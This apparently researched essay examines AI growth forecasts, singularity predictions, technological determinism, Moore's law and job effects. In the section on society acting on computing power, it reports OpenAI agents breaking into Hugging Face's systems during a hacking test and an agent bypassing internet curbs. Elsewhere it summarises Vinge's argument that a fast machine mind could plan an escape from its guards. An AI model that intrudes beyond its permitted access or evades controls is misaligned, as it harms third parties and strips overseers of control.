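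An economy that invests a quarter of its output, produces 33 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and loses 5 per cent of its capital to depreciation each year grows at about 3 per cent, which is no faster than today. At the same rates of investment and depreciation, growth of 30 per cent would require 1.40 dollars of output a year from each dollar of capital. A 40,000-dollar computer that did the work of an employee worth 60,000 dollars a year would meet that requirement, and halving its price would double its output per dollar. But capital also includes power stations, buildings and mines, whose prices don't follow Moore's law.

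### Where the forecasts diverge

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He put AI's total effect on productivity over ten years at no more than 0.66 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent a year (梁, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, 2026). American productivity (the part of growth that doesn't come from extra workers or capital) normally rises by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year.

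Acemoglu estimated the productivity gain from AI using a theorem by Charles Hulten, multiplying the share of the economy that the technology affects by the average cost saving. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he assumed that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable in 23 per cent of those within ten years. AI would then affect 4.6 per cent of the economy, and an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent there would raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over the decade.

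The multiplication is sound for small changes, so any dispute must be about the inputs. Acemoglu's estimate of which tasks AI could help with came from a study of 2023 language models and is probably too low for those of 2026. If firms automated all 20 per cent of tasks with the same saving, the gain would be 2.9 per cent over the decade. Even if AI made those tasks free, costs would fall by a fifth, or about 2 per cent of extra growth a year. Growth would be much faster only if AI spread to most of the economy or sped up the research that makes everything else more productive. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out both, as well as any new products.

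*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a single model to produce both low and high growth. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The paper does not identify which scenario is most likely. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) lists the assumptions that separate them: how capable and flexible AI becomes, how fast firms adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find something else to do.

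A temporary acceleration would be enough for the extreme scenario. An economy that doubles once in five years grows by about 15 per cent a year over that period, and could then slow down again.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, whose discussion had prompted Quiggin's October post, accept that growth could explode in theory. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, build a textbook model in which it does, then list what must all be true at once:

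- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending on the things that machines produce, and not on scarce materials or personal services.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

They expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and treat 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They also advise forecasters to think about income levels before growth rates. At 4.7 per cent a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30 per cent a year implies a fiftyfold rise in income in 15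 years.

A forecast of very high incomes can still be right, since modern incomes would have looked absurd to a medieval farmer. But the forecaster has to say what people would buy with fifty times their present income, and whether machines could supply it. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, if the economy grew by 12 per cent a year.

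| Estimate | Growth | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.66 per cent more productivity in ten years | Firms automate 4.6 per cent of the economy; research doesn't speed up |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Less than half a point extra by 2030 | AI makes changes at the margins |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 per cent a year as a baseline | AI becomes very capable but spreads slowly |
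| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15 per cent a year by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| Davidson | Possibly over 30 per cent a year before 2100 | Machines replace human workers and output pays for more machines |

### Revenue, adoption and productivity so far

Sales of AI are evidence about the first mechanism, the replacement of other inputs by computing. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 16.3 billion dollars, about 80 per cent of it from metered use. OpenAI expects 35 billion dollars in 2026 and three times as much in 2027. Such growth is very unusual for companies of this size, but 35 billion dollars is only about a tenth of one per cent of American annual output. AI would have to keep growing this fast for several more years before its share of the economy resembled the high-elasticity case.

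Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can be much less than what they gain. A firm that saves $1 million by using $10,000 worth of tokens adds only $10,000 to an AI company's revenue.

Many firms now use AI, but often only lightly. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic, up from 16.6 per cent a year earlier, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 per cent. Ramp's customers may be keener on new technology than most firms. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Such limited use supports Moll and Imas's doubts about fast automation across the economy.

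Ramp's economists looked for signs that AI is replacing workers by measuring how its use varies over the week. Agents that work by themselves can keep running at weekends, so their spread should even out AI use across the week. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Most business use of AI apparently still begins with an employee at work. The test can't rule out growth in autonomous work, because many new office users on weekdays would lower Sunday's share even if agents were doing more every Sunday. An agent that an employee starts on a weekday may also do hours of work that a person would otherwise have done.

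Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the field of AI itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess by METR that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. It also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Better AI models raise productivity in other industries only when those industries use them, and a new drug or material still has to go through trials and into production.

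Productivity statistics combine all three mechanisms. Federal Reserve staff found that AI's effect on total American productivity had been small so far. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI could have caused it. Building data centres adds to GDP while construction lasts, even if no one finds a profitable use for them.

Three and a half years may be too short for an effect to appear. Computers took decades to affect productivity, and as late as 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A similar delay would be compatible with Jones's forecast, but not with the most optimistic ones. According to The Korea Times, Elon Musk expects American growth to double to more than 4 per cent in 2027. That would require about 600 billion dollars of extra output in one year, whereas OpenAI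 forecasts that its own revenue will grow by 70 billion dollars that year.

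## Social change: what is predicted, and whether technology drives it

Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Solomonoff predicted that computers would bring social changes that economic statistics only partly measure, including changes in who works, who holds power and what it means to be a person. They assumed much the same growth in computing but predicted very different societies, so their predictions must also depend on something besides that growth.

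### Four predicted societies

Vinge expected unemployment to come first. By 1993, programs for mathematics and engineering design had already taken over a lot of drudgery. He thought automation would move into increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Machines more intelligent than people would then begin what he called the Posthuman era. The worst outcome he described was human extinction, and the best was that people would enlarge their own minds and become their own successors.

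Vinge argued that people could not keep such machines under control. A mind that thinks a million times as fast as its guards would have about 19,000 years' worth of thinking time to plan an escape during one week of their time. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without them. This argument overlooks customers who would pay more for a machine that reliably follows instructions.

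Vinge's most dramatic claims also depend on more than faster hardware. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that simply runs faster, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering "strong superhumanity", meaning minds profoundly different from ours. More computing power can make a mind run faster, but we can't predict from the hardware trend when anyone will know how to build a strongly superhuman one.

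Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's limit to prediction on the Extropians mailing list, in a debate Hanson hosted. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects can't understand people but still cope with the human behaviour that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and cockroaches thrive in our homes. He suggested that people might likewise predict some simple things about far superior minds. Vinge replied that his idea left the form of the later world entirely open. Hanson concluded, with some frustration, that Vinge's singularity just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

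Kurzweil predicted much more continuity. He expected people to connect their brains to machines until most of civilisation's intelligence was nonbiological. He still considered this a human civilisation, because the machines would derive from the design of the brain and because people already depend on their technology. The new intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who chose to remain unenhanced. Looking after these people would take only a trivial part of the machines' abilities.

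Kurzweil argued at length that the merger of humans and machines was technically feasible, but he mostly assumed that superior minds would continue to care for everyone else. Language models also weaken his claim that machine minds would descend from human ones, since developers did not build them by copying a brain. The models draw heavily on human writing, but that doesn't make them a continuation of the people who wrote it.

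Kurzweil was more doubtful about whether a copied person would survive. Suppose a company scanned his brain while he slept, built a working copy and told him it no longer needed the original. He would object, since he would still be there. But if surgeons replaced his neurons a few at a time, he and his friends would probably say that he was the same person throughout, although the result would be the same as in the first case. He used the puzzle to show that consciousness is a difficult subject. The puzzle also leaves open whether people who "merge" with machines become more capable or are gradually replaced.

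In a 1998 paper, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and growing computing power to a rising flood. The water had already covered arithmetic and record-keeping, and was reaching chess and theorem proving. The highest peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people. In his book *Robot* (1999), he expected that robots would eventually do all essential work. He suggested that governments could tax the automated companies and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until most people lived on them.

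Moravec gave the clearest mechanism of the four. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more tasks for less than a worker's wage, and competition pushes companies to use them. His prediction that machines would prove theorems before they mastered physical work has also held up fairly well. AI systems now prove theorems, but no robot can do all the work of an ordinary cleaner. The pensions he predicted do not follow from this mechanism, because cheap computing does not make a government tax the owners and share the proceeds.

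Solomonoff worried about the speed of discovery. He listed about a century of advances, among them relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers, each of which might take a person years to understand. He imagined all of them arriving in one year, and called the effect "future shock", a term the writer Alvin Toffler had popularised. His equations model the growth in the number of machine researchers, but not the limit on how fast people can adapt. He ended with suggestions for making better use of rapid progress, so he evidently believed society would still have some choice.

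| Writer | Predicted change | How computing power leads to it | What the writer argues and assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Superhuman minds end the human era | Faster minds escape control | Argues that control will fail; leaves the later society open |
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines | Engineers copy and extend the brain | Argues that merger is feasible; assumes goodwill towards the unenhanced |
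| Moravec | Robots do the work and people live on pensions | Machines become cheaper than workers | Argues that workers lose their jobs; assumes governments share the income |
| Solomonoff | Discoveries come too fast to absorb | Machines enlarge the scientific community | Calculates the growth; assumes people adapt slowly |

### Groups that change at different speeds

All four predictions treat society mostly as a single unit. Finney suggested in the 1998 discussion that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. He called the result "social shear", in which some people would push ahead as fast as possible, others would hold back, and a third group would try to keep society together.

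Hanson replied that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited economic growth. If that continues, faster invention would add to the stock of unused ideas without speeding up most people's lives by the same amount.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, expected each nation to contain many coexisting civilisations, some incomprehensible to others. People too many software versions behind would find their careers and culture obsolete, though he thought there would always be niches for them. Damien Sullivan argued that something similar had already happened. No one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, but a company can build one, and poorer countries can't easily copy such companies even when they understand the product. He attributed this to mass literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and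 a working price system.

Sullivan argues that the gap between the groups has social causes and that better computers would not necessarily close it. The concentration of AI spending in a small share of firms in 2026 is a modest example of the shear Finney had in mind, since all of these firms can buy the same models.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society changes in response. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who remarked that the hand-mill produces a feudal society and the steam-mill an industrial capitalist one. Most historians of technology now reject strong versions of this view. They describe how companies, governments and users shape a technology, often choosing among several workable designs.

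Technological determinism combines a claim about what causes technology with a claim about its effects, and either could be true without the other. For example, computing might improve at a pace nobody can alter while its effects still depend on tax law. Or a government might choose to fund a technology and then be unable to prevent the consequences.

Hanson made two observations that count against a simple link from computing speed to social progress. Progress sped up greatly between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Since then, processors have become enormously faster, but the rate of progress has not increased much. Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and would make a difference once their total power exceeded that of human brains. That is possible, but it means the historical record offers little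 support for the prediction.

Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" sounds determinist, but his argument depends on rivalry between people. He thought that even if every government feared the Singularity, advances in automation would bring such economic and military advantages that banning them would only let someone else make them first. This conclusion would no longer follow if rivals could make an agreement and check that everyone kept it.

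Vinge also believed that people could influence the form of the change. In a later talk (Vinge, 2005), he distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. He considered bans futile, but hoped that research on extending human intelligence would help people keep up with events and give more people a say in them. He was thus a determinist about whether the singularity would happen, if it was possible at all, but not about its form.

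The public debate about AI often has the same mixture. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises US senator Bernie Sanders for treating AI as an outside force that acts on society. In an October 2025 video, Sanders warned that automation might destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years. The article objects that such warnings leave people to adapt to AI or build "guardrails" around it, when they could help decide what to build.

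The criticism is only partly fair to Sanders. He takes the technology as given but treats its consequences as a political choice. He also proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job, and a consistent determinist would see little point in such measures.

### Moore's law as a test case

The steady growth of computing power is probably the best evidence for determinism about the causes of technology. The historian Paul Ceruzzi made this case in 2005 and explained his concern in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. He wrote that historians find Moore's law "unnerving" because they usually explain technical change by politics and culture. Yet the upheavals of the 1960s did not affect the growth of chip density. He had suggested that the social explanation of technology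 might have no substance, though he added that he didn't really believe this and had meant to be provocative.

Kurzweil did believe something close to it. Randy Isaac, a research manager at IBM, had described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil instead thought it was one instance of a much deeper evolutionary process, and he found it remarkable that chaotic human competition produced such smooth curves.

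Moore's law looks smooth partly because of how people have stated it. Mollick (2006) found that it is a series of laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. Moore's 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. By the early 1980s the industry was applying the law to the density of memory chips, which had not existed as a product when Moore made his prediction. Memory chips were denser than processors, so they made the curve look better.

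Moore's revised 1975 forecast was also partly wrong. He expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to keep the yearly doubling going for several more years. These devices were sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as memory, so growth slowed almost at once. He was right about the two-year doubling time, but chips had fewer components than he predicted. People remember the successful part of the forecast, which makes the law seem more exact than it was.

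But redefinition can't explain why chips improved so much. In *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, Misa (2019) reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from about 2,000 in 1975 to 600 million in 2005, which means it doubled roughly every 20 months. Misa attributes this pattern to cooperation between companies, which jointly published "roadmaps" with the exact dimensions of future chips and then worked toward the same targets.

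*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) gives Moore himself a larger part, describing his law as a tool he designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which he co-founded, depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. These efforts helped Intel dominate until the mid-2010s.

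### How a forecast can make itself come true

Chipmaking requires many steps that depend on one another. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* why a shared target is so useful in such an industry. The process works roughly like this:

1. A toolmaker has to start work on new equipment years before the chips that need it exist.
2. The equipment will sell only if the other companies' tools and materials are ready at about the same time.
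3. The forecast gives everyone the same date and the same dimensions to aim for.
4. Each company invests because it expects its partners and competitors to invest.
5. The new chips arrive roughly on time, which makes the next forecast more believable.

Moore's law feels like an outside force even to the people who sustain it. According to Mody, the head of a chip company has little freedom to depart from the law's schedule because he believes everyone else will keep to it. The historian David Brock compares the law to an act of Congress, which the industry's leading institutions passed because it helped them coordinate.

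Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, takes the determinist side in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. He accepts that forecasts guide investment, but argues that many exponential trends began before anyone noticed them. Magnetic storage started improving exponentially in 1956, nearly a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson published curves for the cost of reading DNA, reviewers said they knew of no evidence that it was falling exponentially. Kelly also asks why belief in such growth did not produce it in batteries and solar cells, where investors would have welcomed it just as much.

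Kelly is right that belief did not start the growth of computing. Nordhaus's data show rapid growth two decades before Moore's article, though they also contradict the early part of Kurzweil's curve, on which Kelly relies. The solar example is less convincing now. Panel prices fell by about 90 per cent in the decade after 2010, as governments subsidised demand and Chinese manufacturers built very large factories. This looks more like the effect of policy and investment than of a fixed rate built into the material.

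Kelly's own examples show that companies could change the rate of improvement. IBM, which controlled the key patents, raised the density of its disk drives by about 25 per cent a year until competitors improved faster. In 1990 it set a new target of 60 per cent, which shortened the doubling time from about three years to one and a half. Moore recalled that chipmakers had similarly "changed the slope" by moving from a new generation every three years to one every two to get ahead of their competitors.

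But a target can't overcome every physical obstacle, or clock speeds would not have stalled. Miniaturisation was unusually rewarding because it improved speed, cost and power use together, and companies organised themselves to exploit that. Both conditions seem to have been necessary. The social explanation best accounts for why improvements came at regular intervals, while physics best explains why the same effort would have achieved less in most other industries.

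Beliefs about a technology can also start a race. *Technology and Society* gives the example of the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own through the Manhattan Project, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Vinge's argument against bans could work the same way. If every company believes that a rival will build superhuman machines regardless, each has a reason to hurry, and their haste seems to confirm that belief.

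### Why adoption may take decades

The diffusion objection is that technology can improve faster than it affects society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development, adoption and spread of useful products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but the later stages depend on people learning new habits, organisations changing how they work, and courts and regulators deciding what is allowed.

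Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had put small motors on individual machines, rearranged their factories around the flow of work and retrained their staff. Better motors would have done little to speed up these changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They explicitly reject technological determinism and believe people can control AI through ordinary institutions.

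Aschenbrenner had replied to this argument a year earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that companies must do a lot of tedious work to build today's models into their operations. But he expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could join a company like a new employee and use the same software and messages, without the company having to reorganise first. He thought it plausible that such workers would arrive before companies had made full use of the weaker models, and that the economic effects would then come rather suddenly.

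Patel went further in his December 2025 post, arguing that a truly human-like AI worker would spread faster than human employees. It could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already worked well, whereas hiring people is slow and risky by comparison. He concluded that those who blame slow adoption for AI's small economic effect are making excuses for the models' missing abilities.

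Patel's argument is a good answer to the electricity comparison, since a dynamo could not help redesign the factory. It is less convincing about law, because an AI system can prepare a new drug application overnight but can't make trial patients respond faster or settle who is liable for a mistake. The argument also doesn't support the expectation that present models will transform the economy quickly. Patel and the defenders of slow diffusion agree that today's effects are small, but they disagree about what would happen if models could learn a job as a person does.

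### What has happened to jobs

Vinge and Moravec both predicted that machines would displace workers, and economists can now begin to test this. The best-known warning comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar decline. By their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers had grown to 19 per cent, although they found no widespread displacement.

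Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar pattern among 285,000 American firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms did, mainly because they had slowed their hiring, with no rise in dismissals. This kind of displacement is easy to miss because the people affected were never hired.

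Other studies found almost no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier technological changes.

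These findings conflict less than they seem to. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.4 per cent, which a study of the whole labour market could easily miss. The 19 per cent gap is also relative to a comparison group. If employment in that group rose by 10 per cent, the young workers' employment actually fell by about 11 per cent.

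It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm's general troubles should affect staff equally whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. That comparison would not rule out a cause that affected junior programmers in particular. The gap widened in 2026, which makes a temporary shock from 2022 less likely to be the whole explanation.

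Even if AI is the cause, the result depends on employers' decisions. A firm whose programmers become more productive can hire fewer beginners, or it can keep hiring and produce more software. Firms that stop training beginners may run short of experienced staff later, unless AI can replace them too. The evidence so far fits an early stage of Moravec's flood, but unemployment is far from the general unemployment that he and Vinge expected.

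### Society acting on computing power

People have also deliberately slowed the use of computing power. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

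OpenAI stopped again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company was pausing all other training in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It already had the chips and money for this work, but its managers judged that continuing was too dangerous.

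Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more general restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to accept evaluators too. But the only step Anthropic had committed to taking alone was accepting the evaluators, who can report on a company's work without slowing it down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

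These events partly support Vinge's argument about competition. Companies did stop work that promised a commercial advantage, which he would not have expected. But the summer pauses were short and followed accidents. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Vinge predicted, since each company's willingness to stop depends on what it expects the others to do.

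Governments can control computing power more directly through electricity grids. By 2023, data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity. In 2021 the Irish energy regulator had told grid operators to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a congested area, had its own generators and could reduce its demand when asked. New connections around Dublin almost stopped. A milder Texas law, passed in 2025, lets the grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, during an emergency.

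Such rules reverse the direction of cause in the singularity argument, in which computing grows first and society responds. Computing put pressure on Irish households and power stations, but the regulator's response then determined where companies could add more of it. Anyone who claims that influence runs only from computing to society would have to treat decisions like this as minor disturbances. That may be reasonable for a single country, because a company that can't get a grid connection in Dublin can build elsewhere, and total computing power may hardly change. To slow its growth worldwide, governments would need to coordinate at least as closely as the chipmakers did when they followed a common roadmap to speed it up.

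## How the dates are calculated, and how they have fared

The last step of the singularity argument is to predict a date. Writers have made such predictions since the 1960s, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he did not base this date on a curve. Vinge relied on the hardware trend, and in 1993 he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2005 book, according to MIT Libraries (2011), Kurzweil expected scientists to finish reverse engineering the brain by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045.

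The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI programs overtake the best human programmers in March 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead revised the group's forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Dates for human-level AI also come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records.

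| Forecaster | Event | Quantity extrapolated | Threshold | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1966) | Ultraintelligent machine | None; personal judgement | Far better than any person at all intellectual work | By 2000 | Missed |
| Solomonoff (1985) | Infinitely large research community | Computing per dollar and number of machine researchers | None; the equation becomes infinite | About 11 years after machines equal scientists, in his main example | No agreed starting date |
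| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | Computer hardware | At least the power of a brain | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec (1998) | A 1,000-dollar computer matches the brain | Instructions per second per dollar | 10¹⁴ per second | 2020s | About half the speed by 2023 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | A 1,000-dollar computer matches the brain | Calculations per second per dollar | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 400 in ordinary arithmetic |
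| Kurzweil (2005) | A machine passes for human | Computing power and brain data | Success in a Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Singularity | Computing power produced per year | A billion times all human brains | 2045 | Open; hardware behind schedule |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superhuman programmer | Length of tasks AI can complete | Better than the best human programmers | March 2027 | Open |
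| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated programmer | Length of tasks AI can complete | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 | Open |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | None; combined judgement | A set of tests | August 2028 | Open |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI | None; combined judgement | Harder tests, including a physical task | October 2032 | Open |
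| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Artificial general intelligence | None; expert judgement | Better than strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Open |

Vinge's window for a runaway in which machines drive their own progress has about four years left. By Anthropic's own measure, its model led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, so the runaway had at most begun by then.

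*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Armstrong and Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 was 24 years away in 2005, which fits the pattern, but unlike many other forecasters, he has kept to his date as it came closer.

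### Three ways of reaching a date

Moravec and Kurzweil picked a level of computing power and calculated when the trend would reach it. Over long periods the doubling time moves this date most. The threshold matters too, and for a singularity there is no brain to measure it against. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
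2. The world will then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That buys a billion such machines, or 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so each year's new hardware will equal the whole human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

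Kurzweil thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts objects that there is no particular reason to choose a factor of a billion as the threshold, although it might serve as an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened. By Kurzweil's figures, computing grows a billionfold in about 13 years. At a steady rate, a factor of a thousand would have put the singularity around 2036, and a factor of a million around 2041.

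A feedback equation needs no threshold, because the quantity itself becomes infinite. Suppose ability A now grows at the rate g, and this growth rate rises in proportion to A^ε. The time left is then

T = 1/(εg)

In Li and colleagues' example, ε is 0.39 and g corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months, so T is 16.7 months. T would be five and a half years if ε were 0.1, and 54 years if it were 0.01. The date therefore depends most on the exponent ε, which is also the least certain assumption.

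The date depends even on how "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is interpreted. Li and colleagues get 19.0 months if it means the time the first doubling takes, 16.7 months if it means that the starting growth rate would produce a doubling in 4.5 months with compounding, and 11.5 months if that rate would do so without compounding.

Since 2025, many forecasters have instead extrapolated the measured ability of AI models, usually METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table shows when a model would reach longer horizons on METR's two trend lines.

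| Target, at 50 per cent success | Doublings needed | If one takes 89 days | If one takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | Late 2027 | Mid-2030 |

The predicted date depends more on which trend line is used than on whether the task horizon is set at a month or a year. A larger uncertainty is which horizon, if any, corresponds to the singularity, since a model could complete year-long programming tasks and still be unable to run a hospital ward.

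### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best test of a date from a feedback equation has nothing to do with computing. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published their forecast of infinite world population in 1960. They reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat compete, which slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

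dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution becomes infinite at a date t₀:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity. He wanted governments to consider controlling population growth.

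The equation fitted past estimates well, typically missing them by about 7 per cent. The predicted date was also stable. By the trio's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the data of his time to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The trio themselves needed to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last data point.

The forecast continued to look accurate for decades. Umpleby lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula's curve in 1994. The next table compares the formula's predictions with rounded United Nations estimates.

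| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 0.9% |

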